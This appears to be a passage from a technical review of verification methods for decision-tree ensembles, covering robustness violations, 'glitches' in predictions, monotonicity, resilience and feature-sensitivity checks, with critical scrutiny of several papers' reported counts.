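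The distances also show that a classifier could avoid violations on these data at such a small radius. Yang and colleagues prove that if records of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is correct everywhere within distance r of every record. It gives each input the label of the nearest record. An input less than r from a 2 must be more than r from every 6, so it gets the right label. For the MNIST training images, r is about 0.37.

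A tree ensemble could in principle do the same, because L∞ neighbourhoods are boxes and a large enough tree can put a separate box around every training image. Ordinary training falls well short of this, with an average r* of 0.057 for the 2-or-6 model, compared with 0.313 for the robust model. The guarantee covers only the measured images, and a model built from a box around each one might do badly on new images. Still, a violation at 0.004 on this dataset comes from the model or its training, not from a conflict between labels.

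### Class distances in tables

Images are an unusually easy case. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) provides comparable figures for tabular data, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1. It describes a defence called adversarial pruning, which removes training records until the remaining records of different classes are at least 2r apart. The number removed shows how much the classes overlap:

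| Dataset | Training records | Removed for r = 0.1 | Removed for r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 483 | 0 | 10 |
| diabetes | 568 | 33 | 189 |
| covtype, a sample with two classes | 2,000 | 96 | 583 |

At a large radius, the diabetes classes overlap heavily and a third of the records must be removed. This supports the general claim that many violations in tabular data reflect real disagreement between labels. This evidence applies less well to the smaller radii used in the violation counts.

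For the ordinary diabetes model, the radius was 0.004, so two training inputs in the same neighbourhood differ by at most 0.008 in every feature. Chandra and colleagues found 349 anticipated violations in a sample of 800 test points. Yet removing 33 of the 568 records, or 6%, eliminates every conflict at distances below 0.2, which is 25 times 0.008. Each test point with an anticipated violation would therefore have to lie within 0.004 of one of a small group of records like these, which seems implausible for 44% of the sample.

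The count of 104 anticipated violations for the ordinary breast-cancer model is also questionable. At ε = 0.067, an anticipated violation needs two differently labelled records at most 0.134 apart, but the pruning experiment found no differently labelled pair closer than 0.2 among 483 records. Those records are about 71% of the dataset and, if they were selected at random, contain about half of all possible pairs. The full dataset could contain a few close conflicts that the selection missed, but they would have to be near a large share of the test points to produce that many violations. The count for the robust model is easier to believe because its radius of 0.278 covers more than half of each feature's range, so a single unusual record could fall in the neighbourhoods of many test inputs.

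### Totals that need explaining

The totals themselves raise three further questions.

The samples of Chandra and colleagues seem too large for the datasets that Chen and colleagues used. Diabetes and breast-cancer have 8 features each, so 100 test points per feature makes 800 points for each dataset. The test sets of Chen and colleagues contain 154 and 137 records, and the full datasets, including training data, contain only 768 and 683. A sample of 800 different test points is therefore impossible if Chandra and colleagues used the same data. The digit sample would have needed at least 35,700 images, from a dataset of 13,866. For the ordinary digit model, the reported 2,352 violations exceed the 1,990 images in the test set.

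Sampling the same record more than once would make such numbers possible, but the counts would then not show how many different test points have violations. For example, if the 392 violations of the robust diabetes model all come from the test set of Chen and colleagues, they involve at most 154 different records. The ijcnn1 and webspam samples do not have this problem, because those test sets contain 91,701 and 50,000 records.

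The totals also follow a strange pattern. Seven of the ten are exact multiples of the number of features:

| Model | Violations | Features | Violations divided by features |
|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer, robust | 200 | 8 | 25 |
| breast-cancer, ordinary | 120 | 8 | 15 |
| diabetes, robust | 392 | 8 | 49 |
| diabetes, ordinary | 352 | 8 | 44 |
| ijcnn1, ordinary | 396 | 22 | 18 |
| MNIST (2 or 6), robust | 784 | 784 | 1 |
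| MNIST (2 or 6), ordinary | 2,352 | 784 | 3 |

The sample sizes are multiples of the feature count by design, but the number of violations need not be. One whole number in eight is a multiple of 8, so a single such total is weak evidence of a pattern. Only one in 784 is a multiple of 784, and both digit totals are. The totals for the robust ijcnn1 model and the two webspam models are not multiples of their feature counts. Chance is unlikely to explain all seven multiples, but the totals alone don't show the cause. They also leave it unclear whether each violation belongs to a separate test point.

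The webspam results are also puzzling, because at the same radius of 0.004 the robust model has 461 violations and the ordinary one has 125. Chen and colleagues found the robust model to be more robust, with an average r* of 0.015 against 0.00076 for the ordinary one. Chandra and colleagues list 76 features for the robust model and 99 for the ordinary one, so the ordinary model's sample should also have been larger.

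The average implies a far larger count for the ordinary model. If more than 19% of the inputs that Chen and colleagues measured had an r* of 0.004 or more, those inputs alone would push the average above 0.00076 (0.19 × 0.004 = 0.00076). So at least 81% of the inputs must have a violation within 0.004, which in a sample of 9,900 test points would be about 8,000 violations, not 125. The two studies may have scaled the features or selected their inputs differently. Until the reason is known, the webspam rows should not be used to compare ordinary and robust training.

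### Whether each violation has a counterexample

All these counts come from treeVerification. If Chandra and colleagues counted its failed proofs as violations, some of the violations may not exist.

Running the model on the training inputs in the neighbourhood is a very quick check for anticipated violations and requires no search. If the model gives two of these inputs different predictions, at least one of the two gets a different prediction from the test input and is therefore a counterexample. If the model gives them all the same prediction, it has misclassified at least one of them, and the check does not settle whether there is a violation.

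The other two kinds need an attack or an exact solver. On similar hardware, at the average solving times that Chen and colleagues report, settling all 258 cases for the robust ijcnn1 model would take about 11 minutes, and settling every case for all ten models would take about two days. Exact solving would also give the exact r* and a counterexample for each case. A researcher could then check whether the counterexample lies on the side of the neighbourhood where the training labels differ, a check that the three-way scheme does not include.

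### Why small neighbourhoods are usually empty

The share of inconclusive violations depends heavily on the number of features. A neighbourhood of radius ε covers a share 2ε of each feature's range, if the features run from 0 to 1 and the neighbourhood does not cross an edge. With d features, it covers a share (2ε)^d of the input space. If n training inputs were spread evenly, the expected number in the neighbourhood would be

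n × (2ε)^d

With 10,000 training inputs, 2 features and ε = 0.1, this is 400. With 22 features and the same radius, it is about 4 × 10^−12. Solving the formula for ε gives the radius at which a neighbourhood would contain one training input on average:

| Data | Features | Training inputs | Radius for one expected neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| invented example | 2 | 10,000 | 0.005 |
| diabetes | 8 | 614 | 0.22 |
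| ijcnn1 | 22 | 49,990 | 0.31 |
| MNIST (2 or 6) | 784 | 11,876 | 0.49 |

For the digits, the neighbourhood would have to cover almost the whole range of every pixel. More data hardly helps, because with 22 features, halving the radius while keeping the same number of neighbours takes 2^22 (about 4 million) times as many training inputs.

Real records are spread unevenly because features are correlated, many features take only a few values, and some records are almost copies of others. Neighbourhoods around test inputs therefore contain more training data than the formula predicts. On the robust ijcnn1 model, two-thirds of the violations had at least two training inputs within 0.004 on all 22 features, which is possible only if the data are extremely concentrated. A third of the violations on this model were still inconclusive.

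The digit models have no inconclusive violations, although they have by far the most features. Two separately written digits rarely match to within one brightness step in every pixel, even if they are the same digit, so almost every violation at this radius should be inconclusive. This discrepancy adds to the doubts about these counts.

Increasing ε until the neighbourhoods contain enough data changes the robustness question. A radius of 0.3 on every feature allows changes that would describe a different applicant rather than a measurement error. It is better to keep the radius of the robustness check small and separately measure the distance to the nearest training input with a different label, which is possible even when the neighbourhood is empty. If the prediction changes at a distance of 0.004 and the nearest such training input is 0.8 away, the training data provide no reason for a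 change so close to the test input. If the two distances are similar, the violation may mark the boundary between the classes.

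## Predictions that flip and flip back

A single change of prediction near a test input may be an ordinary class boundary, even if no training input nearby explains it. Chandra and colleagues therefore propose a better sign of a fault, the glitch, in which the prediction changes and then changes back as one feature rises. Their example is a university that rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. A single cut-off could explain the change between 8.6 and 8.65, but not all three decisions.

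### The size of a glitch

A glitch consists of three inputs, x⁻, x and x⁺, which differ in only one feature. That feature rises from x⁻ to x and again from x to x⁺. The model's output at x must be either lower than at both other points (a "canyon") or higher than at both (a "hill"). The magnitude of the glitch is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer points:

magnitude = min( |f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)| ) / |x⁺ − x⁻|

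If 0 stands for refusal and 1 for acceptance, both jumps in the admissions example are 1 and the distance is 0.1, so the magnitude is 10.

The three-tree credit model has a glitch in x1 when x2 = 5. The sum is +2 (approve) at x1 = 5.4, −1 (refuse) at 5.6 and +2 (approve) at 5.9. Both jumps are 3 and the outer points are 0.5 apart, so the magnitude is 3 / 0.5 = 6. Moving the third point closer to 5.8 raises the magnitude towards 3 / 0.4 = 7.5, but it stays below 7.5 because the prediction at exactly 5.8 is still "refuse".

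With x2 = 4, the sums at the same three values of x1 are −1, −4 and −1. This pattern also fits the formal definition, although the prediction is refusal for all three applicants. Chandra and colleagues excluded such cases from their searches by requiring the prediction itself to change and change back.

The magnitude depends on the units. If x1 is an income in thousands of dollars, recording it in dollars cuts the magnitude from 6 to 0.006. Chandra and colleagues therefore scale every feature to between 0 and 1 before comparing models.

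The definition sets no limit on the width of a glitch. Most of their searches use a magnitude threshold of 0.001. On a scale from 0 to 1, two jumps of slightly more than 0.001 are enough, even if the three points span the feature's whole range. A search at this threshold therefore finds almost any prediction that changes back.

### Steepness and monotonicity

The Lipschitz constant L of a model is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the distance between the two inputs. Chandra and colleagues prove that no glitch can have a magnitude above L/2. If the outer points are a distance w apart and x lies between them, at distance λw from one and (1 − λ)w from the other, the two jumps are at most Lλw and L(1 − λ)w. The smaller of these limits is largest when x is in the middle, where both equal Lw/2, and dividing by w gives L/2.

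This bound doesn't help with tree ensembles, because a step function has no finite Lipschitz constant. In the credit model, moving x1 from 5.4 to 5.4001 changes the sum by 3, so the ratio of output change to distance is 30,000, and closer points give even larger ratios. The magnitude of the glitch stays below 7.5 only because the strip where the model refuses credit is 0.4 wide.

Monotonicity is a more useful comparison. A model is monotone in a feature if increasing that feature never lowers the output, or never raises it. Such a model cannot have a glitch in that feature, but a model can break the expected direction without having a glitch. For example, a university that accepted grades below 9 and refused all higher ones would have a serious fault, but its decision would change only once as the grade increased.

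Chandra and colleagues sampled 10,000 points for each of ten models and found non-monotone behaviour at 0.6% to 35% of the points, depending on the model. Many of the cases they inspected by hand matched the training data. They concluded that checking for non-monotonicity alone would produce too many false alarms.

They also write that no known tool checks tree ensembles for monotonicity automatically, but others had already automated such checks. Devos and colleagues gave an SMT solver two copies of a boosted model, let one feature differ between their inputs, and checked whether raising that feature could lower the output. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes an automated test that trains a decision tree to imitate the model and uses a solver to find likely violations in that tree.

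*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* applies such checks to models that predict where the ground slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. Stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk. But in a boosted model with 100 trees, the solver found a case where raising the peak ground acceleration from 0.42 to 0.52 g lowered the score by 0.15.

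A second model, trained with a constraint that prevents the score from falling as shaking increases, passed the check. Comparing two copies of the whole ensemble took 480 seconds. Checking the trees one at a time took 0.6 seconds in total, and is enough to prove that the model passes, because if no tree's output falls as shaking increases, the sum of the outputs can't fall. This faster check can't prove a violation, since a rise in one tree's output may outweigh a fall in another's.

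### Three copies of the encoding

Vikriti, the tool that Chandra and colleagues built, extends the MILP encoding of Kantchelian and colleagues. A robustness check starts from a known input and looks for one other point. Vikriti has no starting point, so it makes three copies of the encoding, one for each point of the glitch, and adds these conditions:

- The three points agree on every feature except one, which rises from the first point to the second and from the second to the third.
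- The outer points get the same prediction and the middle point gets a different one.
- The magnitude is above a chosen threshold.

The user can search one feature or all of them, ask for the largest glitch, or restrict the search to the neighbourhood of a test input.

Deciding whether a glitch above a given magnitude exists is NP-complete, even if no tree is deeper than four tests. The proof again starts from 3-SAT. Each clause becomes a pair of trees containing the same three-test subtree, which outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Each tree first tests an extra feature r. One tree in each pair evaluates the subtree when r is low, and the other does so when r is high. For values of r in between, all trees output 0.

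If some assignment satisfies all m clauses, the sum goes from m to 0 and back to m as r rises. If no assignment does, the outer values are at most m − 1. Finding a deep enough canyon therefore solves the formula. The depth of four comes from the test on r and the three tests in the subtree.

One supporting result in the paper, that a glitch always involves thresholds from two different trees, is too strong. A single tree that tests x1 at 5.4 and again at 5.8 can have its output change from approve to refuse and back as x1 increases. The argument shows only that a glitch involves two different thresholds. The NP-completeness proof needs only this weaker result, so the main result still holds.

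### Results for fifteen models

Chandra and colleagues searched for glitches across the whole input space of the ten models used in the violation counts and five others. The table shows how many features have a glitch with a magnitude above 0.001, each solver's average time per feature, and the largest magnitude found. The averages exclude searches that reached the 5,000-second limit. An asterisk means the search for the largest glitch timed out, so a larger one may exist.

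| Model | Trees | Features with a glitch | Gurobi, seconds | Z3, seconds | Largest magnitude found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer, robust | 4 | 1 of 8 | 0.001 | 0.076 | 0.018 |
| breast-cancer, ordinary | 4 | 3 of 8 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| diabetes, robust | 20 | 6 of 8 | 0.2 | 29 | 0.022 |
| diabetes, ordinary | 20 | 8 of 8 | 0.78 | 1,149 | 0.112 |
| ijcnn1, robust | 60 | 12 of 22 | 29 | none finished | 0.11 |
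| ijcnn1, ordinary | 60 | 12 of 22 | 4.5 | none finished | 0.12 |
| webspam, robust | 100 | 68 of 76 | 716 | none finished | 0.116 |
| webspam, ordinary | 100 | 98 of 99 | 393 | none finished | 0.115 |
| MNIST (2 or 6), robust | 1,000 | 254 of 369 | 2,195 | none finished | 0.001* |
| MNIST (2 or 6), ordinary | 1,000 | 249 of 357 | 216 | none finished | 0.04* |
| breast cancer, 22 features | 60 | 11 of 22 | 0.98 | 718 | 0.1* |
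| bankruptcy | 200 | 16 of 16 | 39 | none finished | 0.26* |
| heart failure | 700 | 3 of 3 | 626 | none finished | 0.154 |
| machine failure | 302 | 11 of 16 | 805 | none finished | 0.03* |
| steel-plate defects | 500 | 19 of 21 | 585 | none finished | 2.66 |

Every model has a glitch in at least one feature. Gurobi, which solves the MILP version, was about 1,500 times faster than Z3 on the ordinary diabetes model, and Z3 did not finish any search on ten of the fifteen models.

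Glitches were much rarer close to real data. Around the same test points where treeVerification had reported 5,440 violations, Vikriti found 177 glitches. Of these, 72 were on the ordinary webspam model, 65 on the two ijcnn1 models, 38 on the two diabetes models and one on each breast-cancer model. It found none on the robust webspam model or either digit model.

This rarity doesn't show that glitches are better than other violations at revealing faults, although Chandra and colleagues treat it as an advantage. To show that, experts would have to review samples of both without knowing which were glitches, and find more faults among the glitches. The paper reports an expert review of only one glitch. It also includes a glitch on ijcnn1 that Chandra and colleagues classify as anticipated, because the nearby training data support both the first change and the change back.

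The magnitudes in the table are also hard to interpret. The local search on the robust ijcnn1 model covered a radius of 0.004, so the outer points of its 34 glitches are at most 0.008 apart. If no glitch in the model has a magnitude above 0.11, the smaller jump in each of these 34 is less than 0.001. Either these glitches barely change the score, or the reported numbers do not follow the definition.

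The paper's formulation of the search for the largest glitch makes the second explanation plausible. The solver maximises the smaller jump minus α times the width, but α is also a variable that the solver can set. Making α as small as possible gives the best score, so the solver would maximise the jump regardless of width. The magnitudes are therefore not a safe way to rank the models.

### A case reviewed by three oncologists

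The reviewed glitch is the dip in a breast-cancer model's output that three oncologists independently judged to be an anomaly. It is in "mean concave points", a feature taken from images of sampled cells, which measures how many inward dents the outlines of the cell nuclei have. More dents usually mean a higher likelihood of malignancy. With all other features fixed, the model gives:

| Mean concave points | Malignancy output | Prediction |
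|---|---|---|
| 0.0507 | 0.80 | malignant |
| 0.0526 | 0.29 | benign |
| 0.0539 | 0.71 | malignant |

According to scikit-learn's *Toy datasets* documentation, this feature ranges from 0 to 0.201 across 569 cases. The whole glitch spans 1.6% of that range.

Its magnitude on the scaled feature is about 26, roughly 260 times the largest magnitude in the table for what appears to be the same model. The search that timed out there must therefore have stopped far short of the maximum.

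The printed record cannot belong to a real patient. Its standard error for the nucleus radius is −0.6, but a standard error cannot be negative, and the values in the dataset range from 0.112 to 2.873. Two pairs of values are also impossible. The "worst" value of a feature is the mean of its three largest measurements, so it cannot be lower than the overall mean. In the record, the worst area is 653.6 and the mean area is 698.8, while the worst symmetry is 0.199 and the mean symmetry is 0.2.

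The negative number alone does not explain the glitch. Training puts at least one record on each side of every threshold, so the lowest threshold for the radius error must be above the smallest value in the training data. Replacing −0.6 with that smallest value would reach the same leaves and give the same three outputs.

But such a small radius error would not fit the rest of the record. For roughly circular nuclei, the listed perimeter and area errors both imply a radius error of about 0.5. The model might give different outputs at that value, and running it on a corrected record would show whether it does.

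The case still shows that a trained model can contain a narrow dip that contradicts medical knowledge, and that a solver can find it. It doesn't show that any patient would get a wrong result, and one example chosen by the researchers can't show how often glitches are faults. The paper does not report what the oncologists were asked or whether they saw the impossible values.

A monotonicity check would also have caught this fault, because the drop from 0.80 to 0.29 already contradicts the expected direction. Checking whether the prediction flips back is more useful for features where nobody knows the right direction.

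### Relationships that really rise and fall

Some glitches are correct. XGBoost's documentation page *Monotonic Constraints* uses simulated data in which the outcome depends on x1 through 5x1 + sin(10πx1). At x1 = 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25, this expression equals 1.25, −0.25 and 2.25, so a perfect model of these data would have a glitch with a magnitude of at least 1.5 / 0.2 = 7.5. Training with a monotone constraint removes the oscillation, even though it is part of the true relationship.

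Medical data contain wide canyons too, because many measurements have a healthy range with higher risk on both sides. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) also describes hills. In intensive-care records, the risk of death was highest for patients with moderately raised creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, and lower for those with severely raised levels. More aggressive treatment of the sickest patients probably explains the drop, since the use of continuous dialysis rises sharply at 3 and again at 6 mg/dL. Similarly, the risk from high blood sodium starts to fall at 150 mEq/L, where patients get more water and electrolytes.

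A model that learns these hills predicts deaths accurately, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to treat might withhold the treatment that keeps these patients alive. A prediction that flips back can therefore match the data and still need an expert's attention.

The shape of a glitch doesn't establish whether it is a fault either. Lengerich and colleagues search only for hills, because valleys usually mark a healthy range. Their search would have skipped the breast-cancer glitch, which is a valley. Its narrowness is better evidence of a fault, since a healthy range is unlikely to cover only 1% or 2% of a measurement's values. Adding a width limit to the definition of a glitch would make it more useful for finding faults.

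### Faults without a glitch

For the robust webspam model, Chandra and colleagues report 333 unanticipated violations but no glitches around the same test points. These violations may not all be faults, and there are reasons to doubt the count, but if any are faults, the local glitch search missed them. The absence of glitches applies only within 0.004 of the sampled points. A search of the whole input space found glitches in 68 of the model's 76 features.

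A prediction that changes only once can still be wrong. If the credit model refused everyone with x1 above 5.4, but all the training inputs on both sides of that threshold were approved, the training data would not support the refusals. This would not be a glitch, though, because the decision never changes back.

The definition also covers changes in only one feature at a time. Suppose a model approves applicants whose x1 and x2 are both at most 5 or both above 5, and refuses everyone else. An applicant who moves from (4.9, 4.9) to (5.1, 4.9) and then to (5.1, 5.1) is approved, refused and approved again, although neither feature falls. If only one feature varies, the decision changes only once, so the model has no glitch by this definition. Chandra and colleagues leave glitches that involve changes in several features to future work.

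### Sparse data as a possible cause

Chandra and colleagues conjecture that most glitches arise where the model had little training data, but they have not tested this. Their counts fit the conjecture, since glitches are widespread across the input space and rare around test points. But the local searches cover so little of the space that they would probably find few glitches even if the conjecture were false.

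*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), which uses the Christchurch data, similarly attributes the reversed effect of shaking to sparse or imbalanced data and corrects it by editing the model's curves.

Sparse data is probably not the whole explanation. The Christchurch verification study used an explainable boosting machine, a model built from separate curves for features and pairs of features. Forcing its predicted risk to rise with shaking lowered its accuracy on test sites from 80.1% to 70.5%. If predicted risk fell with stronger shaking only where there were few data, preventing this should have lowered accuracy much less. Within a single earthquake, the strength of shaking depends heavily on location, so it may partly stand in for soil conditions that the model does not include.

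Retraining on resampled data would help distinguish these explanations. Lengerich and colleagues fit their models to 100 random resamples to see which jumps persist. A glitch that disappears in many of the retrained models probably depends on a few training records, while one that persists in nearly all of them more likely reflects a pattern in the data. An expert would then have to judge whether that pattern makes sense.

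## What a sample of test points leaves out

A verifier run on a test set examines only the test records and their neighbourhoods. The next applicant will have slightly different figures, so their neighbourhood will include inputs that the verifier has not checked. In the three-tree credit model, the prediction is constant within 0.3 of (5, 5) but not within 0.3 of (5.2, 5). A test set containing (5, 5) therefore makes the model look more robust than one containing (5.2, 5) instead.

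*Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a single decision tree and ten test points. An attacker may change the two features by at most 0.75 in total. The tree classifies nine of the ten points correctly and is robust at seven. On a second set of ten points close to the first, it again classifies nine correctly but is robust at only four, because more points lie near a boundary.

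### Resilience

Calzavara and colleagues therefore propose a stricter measure. Let N(x) be the set of inputs that could have appeared in the test set instead of x, such as all those within a small distance of it. A model is resilient at x if it meets two conditions:

- Its prediction at x is correct and constant throughout the neighbourhood of x.
- For every z in N(x), its prediction is also constant throughout the neighbourhood of z.

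The second condition does not require the correct label of z. A model's resilience on a test set is the share of test inputs at which it is resilient, so it cannot exceed the share at which it is robust. In the example with ten points, resilience is 40% for both sets.

In the earlier example, with ε = 0.3, the credit model was robust for two of the five applicants, (5, 5) and (3, 3), so its robustness is 40%. If each applicant's figures could have differed by up to 0.2, the model is resilient only for (3, 3), so its resilience is 20%. It is not resilient for (5, 5) because that applicant's figures could have been (5.2, 5), where the model is not robust.

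If both distances use the L∞ norm, resilience amounts to ordinary robustness at a larger radius. Suppose N(x) has radius 0.2 and an attacker can move any input in it by up to 0.3. The attacker can then reach exactly the inputs within 0.5 of x, so the model is resilient at x if it is correct there and its prediction is constant within 0.5. A single check at the larger radius is enough in this case, although Calzavara and colleagues write that ordinary verifiers cannot readily prove resilience. In their experiments the attacker can change only one feature, so the reachable inputs form one box per feature. A tool that accepts any box, such as VoTE, could check these one at a time.

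### Finding stable regions without a test set

Calzavara and colleagues instead analyse the model alone to find regions where no allowed change can alter the prediction. For any test input x, they can then check whether N(x) lies inside such a region.

Their method uses symbolic attacks, each consisting of a box of starting inputs, a box of inputs the attacker can turn them into, and the cost of doing so. The 2021 version of *Beyond Robustness* works through the tree from the ten-point example, this time with an attacker who can change one feature by up to 1. The tree first tests whether x1 is at most 10. If it is, the tree predicts "positive" when x2 is at most 5. Otherwise, it predicts "positive" when x2 is at most 8.

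An input can reach the left branch in two ways. Either x1 is already at most 10, which costs nothing, or x1 is between 10 and 11 and the attacker lowers it, which costs 1 and uses up the budget. The analysis tracks these possibilities down to the leaves. It then looks for starting inputs that reach one leaf at no cost and a leaf with the other label at a cost of 1. It finds six unstable regions:

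| x1 | x2 | Prediction | Change that reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 10 | above 4, up to 5 | positive | raise x2 above 5 |
| at most 10 | above 5, up to 6 | negative | lower x2 to 5 or less |
| above 9, up to 10 | above 5, up to 8 | negative | raise x1 above 10 |
| above 10, up to 11 | above 5, up to 8 | positive | lower x1 to 10 or less |
| above 10 | above 7, up to 8 | positive | raise x2 above 8 |
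| above 10 | above 8, up to 9 | negative | lower x2 to 8 or less |

Everywhere else, the attacker cannot change the prediction.

For a forest, the analysis starts with the symbolic attacks on all its trees, because the majority cannot change unless at least one tree changes its vote. It discards an attack if the forest certainly predicts the same class before and after it, and marks the starting box as unstable if the two predictions certainly differ. Otherwise, it splits the attack into smaller ones and repeats the check. If it stops early, it counts the undecided boxes as unstable. It may therefore mark some stable inputs as unstable, but it never marks an unstable input as stable, so its resilience figure is a lower bound.

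A developer could also use the stable regions to make a model withhold its prediction everywhere else. Calzavara and colleagues trained a forest of nine trees on the diabetes data. It classified 74.7% of the test records correctly, but only 63.0% were both correct and in a region that the analysis proved stable. Withholding the other predictions would therefore lose correct answers for 11.7% of the records.

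### How far resilience fell below robustness

In the experiments, the attacker could change one feature by 0.03 to 0.20 of its range, depending on the dataset. The table gives the percentage of test records at which each model was robust or resilient. For the "worst nearby set", Calzavara and colleagues drew 100 random neighbours of each test record and, if the model failed at any of them, used one of those. True resilience lies between the values in the last two columns.

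| Dataset | Model | Radius of N(x) | Robust | Robust on worst nearby set | Resilient, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 9 trees | 0.01 | 65.6 | 62.3 | 61.7 |
| Cod-RNA | 9 trees | 0.01 | 67.7 | 62.5 | 60.5 |
| Breast-cancer | 9 trees | 0.05 | 94.1 | 93.3 | 88.9 |
| Sensorless, two classes | 9 trees | 0.03 | 99.2 | 94.2 | 90.5 |
| Sensorless, two classes | 9 trees, robust training | 0.03 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
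| Sensorless, two classes | 1 tree of depth 5 | 0.03 | 93.3 | 40.1 | 39.9 |

The single tree on the motor-sensor data looks safe on the original test set, but more than half the records have a fragile input within 0.03. For the forest on the same data, robust training almost eliminated the difference between the test points and the inputs near them.

A random test set is very unlikely to be as bad as the worst nearby one, which combines the least favourable choice for every record. Calzavara and colleagues also drew 100 complete test sets at random for a forest of seven trees on the motor-sensor data. The share of robust records stayed between 98.5% and 99.6%, while the lower bound on resilience was 91.2%. Resilience is therefore a useful guarantee but a poor predictor of the result on the next test set.

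On small datasets, the choice of records affects the measured share of robust records at least as much as small shifts in their values. Moving the diabetes records by up to 0.04 produced shares between 63.0% and 70.1%. The test set has only about 154 records, so the margin of sampling error is 7 to 8 percentage points either way.

The stability analysis took seconds for 9 trees on the diabetes data and about 16 minutes for 17 trees. Early tests on MNIST suggested that the analysis may not scale to hundreds of features.

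### Why no useful model is robust everywhere

As the university-admission example showed, a model that predicts both classes on continuous features cannot be locally robust everywhere. If we move in a straight line from an approved applicant to a refused one in steps shorter than ε, the prediction must change during at least one step. The model is not locally robust at either end of that step.

A check of the whole input space therefore has to require something weaker than local robustness at every point. It can let the model withhold some predictions, or count a changed prediction as a violation only if the original prediction was confident. It can also restrict which features may change. If only an applicant's recorded race may change, most pairs of applicants can't be connected by a series of allowed changes, so a useful model can pass.

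### Sensitivity to chosen features

Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, call a model sensitive to a set of features if two inputs that differ only in those features get different predictions. The inputs can be anywhere in the input space, and the chosen features can change by any amount.

To exclude changes between two uncertain predictions, they add a confidence margin p. One input must have a predicted probability of at least 0.5 + p and the other at most 0.5 − p. For the ensemble's sum, this means at least δ for one input and at most −δ for the other, where

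δ = log( (0.5 + p) / (0.5 − p) )

With p = 0.15, δ is about 0.62, and the credit model is sensitive to x1 because at x2 = 5 the sum can change from +2 to −1. With p = 0.3, δ is about 1.39, and the model is no longer sensitive to x1 alone.

Ahmad and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for a single feature and trees of depth 3. They take a 3-SAT formula and add a new variable that must be true. If the formula has a solution, switching the new variable from true to false changes the prediction. If it has none, the prediction is always negative. It remains open whether the problem is also hard for trees of depth 2.

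The SensPB tool uses pseudo-Boolean constraints, which compare a weighted sum of true-or-false variables with a constant, such as 3a + 2b − c ≥ 2. It makes two copies of the ensemble's threshold tests and forces them to agree on every feature outside the chosen set. Other variables record which leaf each copy reaches in each tree. The leaf values must add up to at least δ for one copy and at most −δ for the other.

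SensPB multiplies the leaf values by a large number and rounds them to whole numbers, always in the direction that makes a violation easier to find, so a "not sensitive" result is a proof. A reported pair may fall slightly short of the required confidence, but in the experiments the shortfall was at most about 0.1 in each sum, which was too little to undo the change of prediction.

The table shows results for p = 0.15, with each feature tested separately and a one-hour time limit. The last column gives the average time for a standard SMT encoding.

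| Model | Trees | Features tested | Sensitive | SensPB, seconds | SMT, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer, robust | 4 | 11 | 18% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| breast-cancer, ordinary | 4 | 11 | 36% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| diabetes, robust | 20 | 9 | 44% | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| diabetes, ordinary | 20 | 9 | 80% | 5.8 | 57 |
| Cod-RNA, ordinary | 80 | 8 | 100% | 8.3 | 106 |
| MNIST (two digits), robust | 50 | 10 | 0% | 15 | timed out |
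| ijcnn1, robust | 60 | 23 | 100% | 331 | timed out |
| HIGGS, ordinary | 100 | 10 | 100% | 1,188 | timed out |

The 80% figure must be approximate, because no whole number out of nine equals 80%. The MNIST result covers only 10 of the 784 pixels, but for those pixels it holds for every possible image, which no test set could establish.

Sensitivity to an ordinary feature is not a fault, because models use features that affect the outcome. Sensitivity to a protected attribute such as race is much more serious. But a model counts as sensitive if there is a single pair of inputs that shows it, even if that pair lies in a remote part of the input space.

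### Counting sensitive cells

Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, divide the input space into cells at the ensemble's thresholds and count how many cells are sensitive. The credit model has six cells. A cell is sensitive if changing only the chosen features, and crossing at most a set number of thresholds, can change the sum by more than a chosen amount.

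With one crossing and a gap of 2, all six cells of the credit model are sensitive to x1, because crossing either threshold on x1 changes the sum by 3. But in the three cells where x2 is at most 4.3, the decision is a refusal both before and after the change, so the count includes score changes that do not affect the decision.

Their tool, XCount, represents trees as algebraic decision diagrams. In such a diagram, each node asks whether one threshold test is true, each path ends at a number, and identical parts appear only once. Adding the diagrams of all the trees gives the ensemble's sum in every cell, but the result quickly becomes too large for memory. XCount avoids this by dividing the work:

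1. It chooses two intervals of the sensitive feature, such as x1 up to 5.4 and x1 from 5.4 to 5.8.
2. It prunes every tree once for each interval and subtracts one pruned version from the other. A tree that never tests the sensitive feature gives zero and drops out.
3. It adds up the differences and marks the combinations of the other features for which the total exceeds the gap.
4. It repeats this for every allowed pair of intervals and estimates how many different cells it has marked.

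The last step is difficult because the pairs overlap. In the credit model, each of the two pairs of neighbouring intervals marks four cells, but they share two, so only six different cells are marked. XCount keeps a random sample of marked cells. Before adding cells from a new pair, it removes any sampled cell that the new pair also covers, so that no cell counts twice. If the sample grows too large, XCount discards about half of it at random and halves the sampling rate. At the end, it divides the size of the sample by the sampling rate to estimate the number of marked cells.

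Naik and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the estimate is within a chosen percentage of the true count. For an error of 10% and a probability of 90%, their formula limits the sample to about 6,600 cells, even if there are billions to count. The guarantee does not cover the effect of rounding the leaf values to three decimal places.

In tests on models with 10 to 100 trees, XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems from ten datasets with a 30-minute limit, compared with 721 for the best general-purpose counting tool and 153 for a single large diagram. XCount solved fewer than half the problems for models with more than about 400 thresholds.

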